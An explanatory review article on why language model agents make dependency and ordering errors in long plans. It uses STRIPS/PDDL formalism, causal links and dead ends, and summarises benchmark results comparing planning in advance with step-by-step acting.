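# Dependency and ordering errors in long plans by language model agents

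## Steps, prerequisites and resources

A language model agent is a computer system in which a large language model (a program trained to produce text) chooses actions and other software carries them out. Such agents repair code, fill in web forms, administer servers and steer robots, and one job can take dozens or hundreds of steps. Many steps work only if an earlier step has created the conditions they need. For example, an agent cannot restore from a backup that does not exist, or take a cup out of a closed cupboard. Dependency and ordering errors occur when an agent acts before something the step relies on is in place, does the right things in the wrong order, or uses up something that a later step will need.

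*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as working in a loop. It observes its surroundings, uses its memory to help pick an action, carries the action out and updates its memory with the result. The harness is the software that runs this loop, calls the tools and selects the text the model reads. Papers differ on whether the harness is part of the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as the model plus its harness, while *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the word only for the part that decides what to do next. The definition affects which failures count as the agent's. If the harness trims an old message from the model's input and the model then omits a step it had said it would do, the agent has failed in the wide sense but arguably not in the narrow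 one. The wide sense is usually more practical for ordering errors, because what matters is the step that reached the server.

Writing a plan is also different from acting. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as a function from its history of interaction (every call it has made and every observation it got back) to its next action. A model that reasons at length and then prints a complete plan never extends that history. An agent that acts extends it with two kinds of call: those that inspect the world and those that change it. In principle, acting is no harder than writing a plan, because given enough calls the agent can read the whole task, write the same plan and carry it out.

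### What makes a task long

Wang, Bai and colleagues measure a task's length by the fewest effective actions a perfect agent would need to finish it, which they call the intrinsic horizon. In their example, buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a website has an intrinsic horizon of eight. The number of steps an agent took is a poor measure of length, because an agent that gets stuck on a simple task can take fifty. Chen and colleagues also treat the horizon as a property of the task. They distinguish it from how much text the model can read at once and from whether the system keeps information from one step or session to the next, both of which people often confuse with it.

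Wang, Wen and colleagues doubt that any single count can measure a task's length. One run they describe took 98 agent actions and 22 minutes but changed the outside world only twice, and those two changes caused the damage. They call a task long when its outcome depends on retaining state, maintaining dependencies or recovering from trouble across many interactions.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running series of measurements by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead measures tasks by the time a human expert needs. Dependence between steps still matters under this measure. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out, but it does count debugging a complex system as a long task, because each fix reveals problems that only make sense to someone who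 knows what has already failed. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) also builds its test of agents around dependence, with later activities relying on earlier outputs and on changes to a state that all the activities share.

So the number of steps in a task and how much they depend on each other can vary separately, and even a very short task can have a lot of dependence. The following task has four necessary steps.

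### A server with one free slot

A server holds an old database and has one free storage slot. It sends its traffic (user requests) to the old database. The goal is to store an archive of the old database off-site and send the traffic to a new database. Five steps are available.

| Step | Prerequisites | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | old database, slot free | archive on server | slot free |
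| Upload | archive on server | archive off-site, slot free | archive on server |
| Copy | old database, slot free | new database | slot free |
| Switch | new database | traffic on new | traffic on old |
| Delete old | old database, traffic on new | slot free | old database |

Upload moves the archive instead of duplicating it, which is why the slot comes free again.

A *state* is the set of facts true at one moment. The server starts in the state {old database, slot free, traffic on old}. A *step* is an action that can change the state. Its *prerequisites* (called "preconditions" in the planning literature) are the facts that must hold when the agent takes it. Its *effects* are the facts it makes true or false. A step is *applicable* when all its prerequisites hold in the current state.

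The short notation for this goes back to STRIPS, a planning program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built in 1971. In the form that Nguyen (2026), in *Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan*, gives it, every step a comes with three sets of facts: pre(a), the prerequisites; add(a), the facts it creates; and del(a), the facts it deletes. Then

- step a is applicable in state s if pre(a) ⊆ s, that is, if every prerequisite is among the facts of s;
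- the state after the step is (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a), that is, s without the deleted facts and with the created ones put in.

A step changes only the facts it adds or removes. For example, Archive requires "old database" and "slot free". Both are in the starting state, so the step is applicable. It removes "slot free" and adds "archive on server", which leaves {old database, traffic on old, archive on server}. Copy also requires "slot free", so it was applicable in the starting state but no longer is after Archive.

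The free slot is a *resource*, something that one step uses up and another step may need. The notation represents a simple resource like this as an ordinary fact, "slot free", which some steps delete and others restore. Some versions of the notation, such as the one in *A Planning Compilation to Reason about Goal Achievement at Planning Time* (2025), also let a step require that a fact be absent, but the server example doesn't need this.

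A plan is a sequence of steps. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues call a plan *executable* if every step is applicable when its turn comes, and *valid* if it is executable and achieves the goal. The plan "Copy, Switch" is executable but not valid. Both steps run without error messages and traffic moves to the new database, but no archive exists, so a user who checked only for error messages would miss the failure.

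Planning researchers write such definitions down in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues devised in 1998 for an international competition between planning programs. A PDDL description comes in two files. The domain file holds the kinds of object, the facts that can be true of them and the available steps; the task file holds the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, use a delivery problem as their illustration. The rule that a truck can drive from one city to a connected one belongs in the domain file, while the truck in Paris and the wish to have a package in London belong in the task file. A planner is an algorithm that takes the two files and searches for a plan. For the server, the entry for Copy in the domain file could read:

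```
(:action copy
  :precondition (and (old-database) (slot-free))
  :effect (and (new-database) (not (slot-free))))
```

When every step is written in this form, a program can check whether a plan is valid. But the check relies on assumptions that do not hold on a real server. Classical planning assumes that the planner knows the whole starting state, that each step has exactly the listed effects, that steps happen one at a time, and that only the agent changes the world. In practice, an agent often has to find out whether the slot is free, and a colleague may fill it before the agent uses it.

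### The one order that works

The goal does not require deleting the old database, so the useful steps are Archive, Upload, Copy and Switch. These four steps have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, and only one is valid.

Twelve of the orders begin with Upload or Switch and fail at once, because there is no archive to upload and no new database to switch to. Six begin with Copy, which succeeds but fills the slot, leaving no room for Archive and no archive for Upload. Switch is still possible, but the step after it must be Archive or Upload, and either fails. The last six begin with Archive. Two of these continue with Copy, which fails because the slot is full, and two continue with Switch, which fails because there is no new database. The other two continue with Upload, after which Copy must come before Switch to create the new database. The only order that works is Archive, Upload, Copy,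 Switch, and it ends in the state {old database, archive off-site, new database, traffic on new}, which contains the goal.

The job consists of two errands, each with an obvious order. An archive must exist before it can go off-site, and a new database must exist before it can take traffic. Six of the 24 possible orders respect both rules, but with only one free slot, just one of those six works. Someone who planned each errand correctly on its own and then interleaved them at random would fail five times out of six, because the errands interfere only through the slot, which is not part of either errand. With two free slots, all six orders would work.

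### Missing steps and ordering errors

An agent's plan has a *missing step* when no step supplies a prerequisite that a later step needs. For example, the plan Archive, Copy, Switch stops at Copy because the archive fills the slot and no step clears it. A plan has an *ordering error* when it contains all the needed steps but one comes too early or too late. The plan Archive, Copy, Upload, Switch also stops at Copy, in the same state and for the same reason, but here the plan includes Upload, which frees the slot, and places it one step too late.

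A command fails in the same way whether the agent left out a prerequisite or planned it too late, so the two errors can only be told apart by checking the rest of the plan. An agent that decides one step at a time may not have a plan to check. If it tries Copy while the slot is full and the run ends there, we can't be sure whether it forgot Upload or would have done it later.

Existing classifications define ordering errors differently. *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024), a test of language models on household tasks in simulators, sorts the steps that a simulator rejects into missing steps, wrong order, additional steps (opening a box that is already open) and affordance errors (the object does not permit the action). It counts fetching something from a box that the agent never opened as a missing step. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a test of agents on business software, has a category for dependency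 ordering errors and explicitly excludes missing steps from it. Wang, Bai and colleagues group faulty sub-plans and faulty order under "planning error". Counts of ordering errors from these schemes therefore cannot be compared directly.

### Causal links

Checking every order shows that only one works for the server, but it doesn't explain why, and it is impractical for longer plans because twenty steps have more than two quintillion orders. Planning theory has a better tool, the *causal link*, which records that one step supplies a fact that a later step needs. Upload supplies "slot free" to Copy, and Copy supplies "new database" to Switch. One can also treat the starting state as a first step that creates the initial facts, and the goal as a last step that has the goal's facts as its prerequisites.

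A link is safe only if no third step destroys the fact after it is supplied and before it is used. A step that could do so is a *threat* to the link, and must be moved before the step that supplies the fact or after the step that uses it. Austin Tate introduced causal links in the 1970s for a planner called NONLIN, and they became the basis of partial-order planning, in which a plan fixes only the orderings that matter. *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (2024) gives the standard test for such a plan, which is valid if and only if every prerequisite of every step has a causal link and no link has a threat. Tate's procedure also saves work while a plan is unfinished because, as McAllester and Rosenblatt point out in *Systematic Nonlinear Planning*, it does not have to establish whether a prerequisite would hold in every order the steps could still take.

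Links give the valid order for the server in a few lines. Archive and Copy both need a free slot, and Upload is the only one of the four steps that frees one.

1. Upload needs the archive, so Archive comes before Upload. Archive must therefore take its free slot from the starting state.
2. Copy deletes "slot free", which makes it a threat to that link. It cannot come before the starting state, so it has to come after Archive.
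3. Copy now needs a free slot of its own. The one from the starting state is gone, because Archive has used it. Only Upload can supply another, so Upload comes before Copy.
4. Switch needs the new database, so Copy comes before Switch.

The steps Archive, Upload, Copy and Switch are now in a single line, with no freedom left.

The second line of this argument shows why an agent can easily go wrong on such tasks. At the start, Copy's prerequisites hold, the command will succeed, and nothing in the current state marks it as a mistake. But it breaks a link between the starting state and Archive, a step that the agent has not yet taken and may not yet have thought of. Checking the next step's prerequisites, however carefully, catches steps that come too early for their own needs but not steps that remove something another step needs.

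### Dead ends

An agent can often repair an ordering error. If it tries Copy straight after Archive, the server returns an error, the state doesn't change, and the agent can run Upload and try again. A *dead end* is a state from which no sequence of available steps reaches the goal. The *point of no return* is the step that takes the agent from a state where the goal is reachable into a dead end. Wang, Bai and colleagues give an example from a database migration, in which the agent deletes the backup before the data transfer is complete and cannot recover.

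According to Nguyen's paper, when prerequisites only require facts to be present, extra facts never block a step, so any sequence of steps that reaches the goal from one state also reaches it from every state that contains the same facts and more. If steps only added facts and never deleted them, a solvable task would therefore have no dead ends, because the original plan would still work whatever the agent had already done. Dead ends require deletion, so the steps to watch are those that use up, overwrite or discard something. On the server, Copy is such a step when it comes first. It takes the only free slot and makes the goal permanently unreachable, even though Delete old can free the slot later. Neither Copy nor the Switch that may follow it produces an error message.

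## Breaking rules the agent has been told

An agent working on a real server may fail because nobody told it a rule. Planning tests can rule out that explanation because they give the model every prerequisite and effect in writing. A validator (a program that runs a plan through the rules) checks each step. If the model takes a step whose prerequisites aren't met, it has broken a rule it was given.

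Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues built such a test from 50 tasks, with eight solvable and two unsolvable tasks in each of five domains. Three of the domains are standard in planning research. In Blocksworld, a robot arm restacks blocks one at a time and can lift only a block with nothing on top. In Gripper, a robot with two hands carries balls between rooms, and in Logistics, trucks and planes deliver packages. The team wrote the other two, LoadBalancing and Hospital, so that models could not have memorised solutions. The validator uses a PDDL description, but the models receive only prose, which GPT-5 wrote from the PDDL files and the team checked by hand.

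The first LoadBalancing task resembles the server example. Servers s1 and s2 can each handle three "buckets" of traffic. Bucket b1 is on s1, b2 is on s2 and b3 is unassigned. The goal is to have all three on s1, with s2 powered off. According to the prose, a server must have no load before it can be powered off. The shortest plan takes b2 off s2, assigns b2 to s1, assigns b3 to s1 and then powers off s2. Powering off s2 first is an ordering error, which the validator rejects because the load is 1 and the rule requires 0. In the Hospital tasks, it is easy to miss a step because a discharged patient leaves a dirty bed that staff must clean before another patient can use it.

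The study covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. None is a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

### Planning in advance

In 1,200 of the study's 1,800 runs, the model had to write a complete plan or declare the task unsolvable. The team compared a direct request with five prompting strategies. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model reasons in writing before giving its plan. Plan-and-Solve has it list subgoals and ordering constraints first, and Step-Back has it list the task's general constraints. With Self-Refine, the model criticises and revises its draft, and with Tree of Thoughts, it compares several partial plans and extends the best ones.

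GPT-4o with chain-of-thought did best, with valid plans for 31 of the 40 solvable tasks (77.5%). But across the four models, 46% to 64% of the plans for solvable tasks contained an inapplicable step, depending on the strategy. These plans made up 89% of the failures. Only 2.5% to 9% of plans ran to the end but missed the goal, so a plan that broke no rules was usually valid. The paper doesn't separate inapplicable steps caused by missing steps from those caused by ordering errors.

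Listing ordering constraints first may help stronger models. Plan-and-Solve raised GPT-4o from 57.5% to 75% and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 45% to 65%, but it did little for the two smaller models. Step-Back left GPT-4o at 57.5%, raised Flash by 12.5 points and lowered Flash-Lite by 5 points. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, which required a gain of 25 points because there were only 40 tasks.

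Plan length did not reliably predict difficulty. No model, under any strategy, planned the Blocksworld task whose shortest solution has 14 steps, but the best configuration solved every Logistics task, including one that needs 63 steps. Long Gripper plans mostly repeat a simple pattern. In Blocksworld, building one part of a tower can interfere with building another, much as the two errands on the server need the same slot.

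### Acting one step at a time

In the other 600 runs, the same models worked as agents with nine tools. Seven tools only return information, such as the current state or the rules for an action. Of the other two, one carries out a step and one ends the run. The runs used three agent designs. A ReAct agent writes reasoning and makes one tool call per turn. The Reflexion design adds a memory of lessons from badly formed calls. The critic design adds a second call to the same model, which approves or rejects each proposed step before it takes effect.

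A single inapplicable step ended an agent's run, just as one such step made a whole written plan invalid. Every model still did worse as an agent than when writing a plan.

| Model | Direct request for a plan | Best planning strategy | ReAct agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 65.0% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 27.5% | 7.5% |

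The 77.5% comes from the best of six planning strategies and the 40% from the best of three agent designs, which makes the gap look large. GPT-4o's score falls by 17.5 points between the two simplest set-ups. But a ReAct agent also reasons in writing before it acts, so chain-of-thought may be the fairer comparison.

The agents' instructions warned that one invalid move would end the run and advised them to check the state when unsure, but they checked it before only 7.3% of their actions. In 58% of the runs with at least one action, the agent never checked the state. Inapplicable steps ended about two thirds of the runs on solvable tasks and accounted for 84% of failures.

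This lack of checking can't be the whole explanation, because a model that writes its plan in advance does better, even though it can't check the state either. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the agents commit to single steps before they have a complete plan, relying on beliefs about the state that they seldom check. This explanation is plausible but untested. Under the prompt, the agents had to propose one action at a time, although they could plan ahead in their reasoning.

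The critic did not help any of the four models. On solvable tasks, inapplicable steps ended 66% of runs with the critic and 67% of runs with plain ReAct. Each rejected proposal also used up a call, so 15% of the runs with the critic ran out of calls, compared with 0.6% for ReAct. The critic read the same history as the agent and could not query the state, so it had no independent way to detect the agent's mistakes about the state.

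### Why acting need never do worse

The paper proves that any method of planning in advance can be turned into an agent that does at least as well on the same tasks, so acting is in principle no harder than writing a plan.

1. The agent makes a fixed number of reading calls, c, that together reveal the whole task. In this test c is four: the overview, the list of objects, the list of actions with their rules, and the current state.
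2. It runs the planning method internally, which uses no calls.
3. If the method declares the task unsolvable, the agent submits that answer. Otherwise it carries out the plan π step by step and then ends the run.

This takes at most c + |π| + 1 calls, where |π| is the number of steps in the plan. The simulator starts in the same state as the validator and applies the same rules, so a plan that the validator accepts also works in the simulator. The agents had a budget of 20 calls or three times the length of the shortest plan, whichever was larger. The first LoadBalancing task would take 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 calls out of 20, and the 63-step Logistics task would take 68 out of 189.

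The proof therefore rules out the environment as the cause of the lower scores. The remaining possible causes are how the agent design presents the task to the model, what the agent chooses to look at, and when it commits to a step. The proof assumes that the initial reading calls reveal everything and that nothing else changes the world in the meantime, and neither is certain on a live server.

Jobs, Vieira da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents*, tested an agent similar to the one in the proof. They instructed OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to read the rules and the state, write a plan, use a tool to check whether the plan was executable, correct it if necessary, and only then act. On Blocksworld, the agent solved 80% of the basic tasks and 70% of those that require moving blocks out of the way temporarily. When the simulator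 showed only the top two blocks of each stack, so the agent could not see the whole task at first, success fell to 60% and the agent needed an average of 3.1 planning attempts instead of 1.1. Each category had only ten tasks, and the agent tried each once.

### Newer models and larger tasks

Doubts about planning by language models go back to PlanBench, a set of tests that Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2023. Its Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and solutions of at most 16 steps, yet models often produced plausible plans that failed validation. Models succeeded far less often when the names of actions and objects were replaced with meaningless ones. Later related work found that plans got worse when models criticized their own work, but improved when a reliable external checker gave feedback.

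Corrêa and colleagues show how much models have improved since then. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some solutions across the domains took more than 1,000 steps. Each model got the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a short checklist, which included a reminder that every step must be applicable. It had one attempt and no tools. For comparison, conventional planners ran on the same tasks for up to 30 minutes each.

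Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks and GPT-5 solved 205. The strongest conventional planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234. Some of the models' valid plans had several hundred steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. A single inapplicable step would have invalidated any of these plans, so the best models can keep track of stated prerequisites over very long sequences.

The results vary by domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 tasks in Childsnack, which involves making sandwiches for children with allergies, while the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 23. In Rovers, where several vehicles collect samples and send data, Gemini solved 16 and the planner solved 31. Gemini also trailed the planner in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a badly pushed box can get permanently stuck.

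In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch. This makes the plan longer but avoids most of the ordering problem, because once all the blocks are on the table, none is in the way of another. It works because the table has unlimited room. Jobs and colleagues limited their table to three to six stacks, so an agent cannot always put every block on the table first.

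### Scrambled names

A model can guess from the name "unload-truck" that loading comes first, without working through the prerequisites. Corrêa and colleagues tested how much models rely on such hints by replacing every name with a random string. This leaves the rules unchanged, so it doesn't affect conventional planners.

| Solver | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with scrambled names (of 360) |
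|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost fewer than 6% of its solved tasks, while GPT-5 lost about a quarter. Part of Gemini's success could come from recognising familiar puzzles, since its reasoning identified Blocksworld, Sokoban and two other domains even without their names. But it lost only seven tasks in total across the four domains it did not identify. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) also disguised Blocksworld, presenting it as an abstract problem about graphs. Gemini 3.0 often found the shortest possible plans.

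Smaller models still depend heavily on names. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually renamed the facts in Blocksworld without changing any rule. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no terms renamed to 40% with all of them renamed, and more plans contained malformed or inapplicable steps.

Deliberately misleading names do more damage, even to reasoning models. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026), they sharply reduced the success of several such models. Asking OpenAI's o4-mini to translate the description back into ordinary terms raised its success in one domain from 60% to 98%. The unfamiliar names had therefore been the main obstacle, since the model could apply the rules once it had sensible ones. This matters outside puzzles because company software is full of abbreviations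 and internal names that a model has never seen.

### Why the two studies differ

GPT-4o's 77.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 245 out of 360 (68%) are hard to compare. GPT-4o's best result came on small tasks, while Gemini's came on newly generated tasks that cover the same range of sizes as the planning competition's test tasks. The two studies also used different input formats and ways of working.

The choice of model probably explains most of the difference. Corrêa and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 the same prompt and tasks, and GPT-4.1 solved 20 while GPT-5 solved 205. They attribute the improvement to GPT-5's training for problems that require reasoning. GPT-4.1, which is newer than GPT-4o but also not a reasoning model, did poorly even though it had the exact PDDL rules and could write its whole plan in advance.

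The effect of the input format is less clear, because neither study gave the same model the same task in both PDDL and prose. PDDL states every prerequisite exactly, while prose can be ambiguous. But a model may find prose easier to relate to things it knows.

*Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison between planning in advance and acting. It tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 102 Blocksworld tasks in both ways, with three minutes per task. When planning, the model wrote whole plans and tried again from scratch whenever a plan was invalid. When acting, it took one step at a time in a simulator and could start over at any time. It solved 65 tasks by planning and 68 by acting, but acting used 5.7 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) per solved task. With one run each, a difference of three tasks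 could easily be chance.

Acting one step at a time is therefore not always worse. Here, an inapplicable step had almost no consequences for the agent. The simulator could also list every applicable step on request, so the agent could have avoided inapplicable ones. The agent still failed on 34 tasks, running out of time on 28 and giving up on six. An agent can know which steps are possible now without knowing which of them leads to the goal.

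Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, found that GPT-5 chose its next one to three actions correctly in 77.4% of cases and wrote correct complete plans in 74.5%. GPT-4o's figures were 57.6% and 19.5%. But the models received a record of the earlier steps and did not have to deal with the consequences of their own mistakes, so the results are weak evidence about complete runs. GPT-5's logic errors, which include wrong order and missing prerequisites, were more common when it chose next actions (16.3%) than when it wrote whole plans (6.3%). This comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks in the two settings differed and a language model graded the answers.

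Neither of the two main studies tested a strong reasoning model acting one step at a time in a setting where a single inapplicable step ends the run. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues left out strong reasoning models, and Corrêa and colleagues tested only complete plans. In both studies, the models also had access to all the relevant facts, and only their own actions changed the environment.

### Results from late 2026

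The newest models make few such errors when a puzzle is small and fully visible. *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (2026) compares seven models on the same boards. The models had to write the shortest complete plan they could find, without tools or feedback. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 all scored 100% for both execution and coordination.

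Other models had much more trouble with coordination than with execution. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.3% for execution and 85% for coordination, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 96.6% and 58%. Even the models with perfect scores did not always produce the shortest plan, and Astra's plans were on average about eight moves longer than the shortest.

Each model produced 960 answers in the main test, three for each of 320 boards. A model that fails on none of the 320 boards could still have a true failure rate close to 1% of boards, which would matter for an agent that does thousands of jobs. An agent can also undo any move in a sliding puzzle by sliding the piece back, so the perfect scores are weak evidence of how models would do on tasks in which a step uses something up.

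### Recognising that no plan exists

Some tasks can't be done, and an agent that doesn't recognise this will keep trying and may change things along the way. In the study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, the models recognised an unsolvable task in only 32 of 360 runs, or 8.9%. Among the written plans, more than half of the correct answers came from a single Gripper task, in which the robot could never pick up a ball. When agents failed to recognise that a task was impossible, about nine in ten runs ended with an inapplicable step. In 1,440 runs on solvable tasks, the models wrongly called a task impossible only once.

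Some kinds of impossibility are easier to notice than others. Sun and colleagues made tasks impossible in four ways, with 100 tasks of each kind, and measured how often models refused them.

| Model | Contradictory demands | Missing information | Missing tool | Inaccessible images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 40% | 75% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65% | 43% | 65% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 19% | 16% | 53% |
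| GPT-4o | 78% | 39% | 30% | 64% |

GPT-4o refused 78% of the tasks with contradictory demands, but in the tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, it recognised an unsolvable task in only 14 of 90 runs. A likely reason is that a contradiction in a request is visible in the text, whereas the planning tasks were often impossible only because of how their rules worked together. In one task, the team had removed the only truck in the destination city, so a model has to follow the delivery to its last leg to see the problem.

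Judging that a step is inapplicable requires checking a few facts about the current state. Judging that a task is unsolvable requires ruling out every possible plan. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, found evidence that these are separate abilities. They gave open models of up to 27 billion parameters 1,040 questions of eight kinds, such as whether a step is applicable or whether a state is reachable. The statistical model that best fitted the answers gives the probability of a correct answer as

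p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the difficulty of the question on each, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Because the two terms multiply, strength in one cannot make up for weakness in the other. If the first term is 0.95 and the second is 0.2, the model answers correctly only 19% of the time.

Larger models and longer reasoning improved the ability to identify applicable steps and their immediate effects, but barely changed the ability to judge what is reachable at all. Giving the models files for recording visited states and dead ends did not raise overall accuracy for seven of the eight models that could use them. The difference between the two abilities could explain why a model that has learned to obey prerequisites still fails to notice an impossible goal, though results from models of this size may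 not hold for the largest ones.

Reasoning models have done better on small samples. An early one, OpenAI's o1-preview, recognised 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld tasks. Jobs and colleagues' o3 agent recognised all ten of the unsolvable tasks in their test, but it also sometimes declared solvable tasks impossible. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same mistake in Göbel and colleagues' simulator. It gave up on six tasks as unsolvable, though it had found valid plans for four of them when it wrote the whole plan in advance.

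## Doing the easy step first

An agent can do things in the wrong order even if every step it takes is applicable. Suppose a household robot has to put a heated mug on the side table, and is standing at the table with a cold mug in its hand. It can put the mug down in one action, or it can go to the microwave, heat the mug, come back and put it down. Putting the mug down immediately breaks no rule and seems to achieve half of the goal.

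Putting the mug down is still a mistake, because the robot must be holding it to heat it. This breaks a causal link, as Copy does on the server when it takes the slot that Archive needs. Unlike the server agent, the robot can undo the damage by picking the mug up again. That takes a few extra actions, but if the robot doesn't notice the mistake, it fails the whole task.

### Six models on household tasks

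Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* that this error is common in models that choose actions without reasoning first. They used ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator with commands such as "go to", "take" and "heat". At each turn, the model received the goal, the history so far and a list of valid actions, and picked one. It could take up to 30 actions per task.

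Three of the six models, JEV from TypeSafe AI, Decider v1.2 from Perplexity and GPT Decisions from OpenAI, are decision models. They return a choice among given options, with a probability for each, instead of writing text. The other entries are general language models that answered the same multiple-choice questions with reasoning disabled. Qwen3.8-27B appears twice because the team tested it both by prompting it to write out its choice and probabilities and by reading the probabilities from its first output token.

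Some tasks have two parts that the agent can do in either order, such as putting two pencils in a drawer. In others, the agent must clean, heat or cool an object before putting it somewhere.

| Model | One object to place | Two objects, any order | Clean, heat or cool, then place |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 77.1% | 70.8% | 14.7% |
| Decider v1.2 | 97.1% | 83.3% | 41.2% |
| GPT Decisions | 88.6% | 62.5% | 26.5% |
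| Qwen3.8-27B, prompted | 77.1% | 79.2% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, direct readout | 77.1% | 75.0% | 17.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.1% | 37.5% | 8.8% |

The last column combines three task types, weighted by the number of tasks that the published percentages imply (68 in total, compared with 24 for two objects). Every model does much worse when the order is fixed.

The columns differ in more than order, though. Heating a mug also requires finding a microwave, which uses up actions. And JEV completed only 46.2% of the tasks that involve examining an object under a lamp, which have no second subgoal to put in order. The results also vary between task sets. GPT-6 Luna's success with two objects rose from 37.5% on the first set to 76.5% on a second. JEV still did badly on the ordered tasks in the second set, completing between 9.7% and 14.3% of each type.

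### Taking the easy part out of the goal

Liu and colleagues therefore tested this choice directly. They collected 116 situations from 66 tasks in which the agent stood at the destination, holding an object that it still had to clean, heat or cool. They asked each model to choose an action twice, changing only the goal and keeping the same history and options.

In 116 situations, JEV was given a goal that required both changing an object and placing it somewhere, such as putting a heated mug on the side table. On average, it gave 63.8% of its probability to the easy placement and 14.6% to actions that led towards the required change, such as going to the microwave. When the goal was only to make the change, such as heating a mug, the averages were 2.5% and 77.6%. The other five models shifted in the same direction.

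Liu and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the required step but that the easier one diverts them from it. The test clearly supports part of this, since JEV can work out how to heat a mug. But the shortened goal also removes the ordering problem, so a model could pass this test without having learned that heating has to come before placement.

A second experiment helps fill that gap by having the models continue from the same situations with different prompts. A general reminder, "Consider possible dependencies among task requirements", changed success rates by between −2.8 and +5.2 percentage points. Adding an example, which explained that a mug must be heated before it goes on the table, helped some models more. Success rose from 41.7% to 58.3% for Qwen with direct readout and from 20.8% to 32.1% for GPT Decisions, but only from 19.0% to 24.1% for JEV. If JEV had simply lacked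 the rule, an example stating it should have helped more.

Decider v1.2 is an exception. It finished the task from 89.7% of these situations without any hint but completed only about 41% of the ordered tasks from the start, so most of its failures on whole tasks probably have other causes.

Another possible explanation is that the models misread the situation and don't notice that the mug is cold. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tested this for 17 fast systems, including JEV, on 19,663 situations from household simulators, customer service, web navigation and other settings. They separately asked each system to choose an action and to answer factual questions about the same situation, such as what the agent was carrying and whether its last action had worked. JEV chose a wrong action in about 24% of situations, and in 73% of those it had answered every factual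 question correctly.

Some of these errors may come from facts that the questions did not cover. To rule that out, Li and colleagues generated situations in which the facts they asked about fully determine the right action. Models that could read all the facts, and could choose perfectly when given the facts alone, still lost 20 to 45 points when they had to do both at once. A short program that combined the models' factual answers chose correctly 96% to 100% of the time.

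Telling a model what to do next may help more than giving it more facts. On ALFWorld, stating the next subgoal raised JEV's accuracy by 16 points, while no set of facts raised it by more than 5. *ScopeAct* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that operate mobile phones. A reasoning model first turns the instruction into an ordered list of subgoals, and a decision model then receives one subgoal at a time. This keeps easier later subgoals from distracting the decision model, but it relies on the reasoning model to get the order right.

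### Models that reason before acting

None of the six models in the study by Liu and colleagues reasoned at length before choosing, so the result may not apply to agents that do. Reasoning helps with single choices. In the study by Li and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol, a reasoning model, chose correctly in 88.4% of situations, compared with 76.3% for JEV. But 85% of its errors also came after it had answered every factual question correctly. These figures combine all the settings, so they do not measure how often the model put an easy subgoal first.

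Results for agents that write out their reasoning on ALFWorld are mixed. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) reports that a ReAct agent using Gemma-4-26B completed 95.8% of tasks with one object to place and 23.5% of tasks with two on its first attempt, but none of the tasks that required cleaning, heating or cooling. This looks like the same pattern, but the agent also completed none of the lamp tasks, so a different problem may be responsible. With Qwen3.5-9B, the agent completed 17.6% of the two-object tasks and between 6.5% and 23.8% of the cleaning, heating and cooling tasks, depending on the type, so there was no clear gap.

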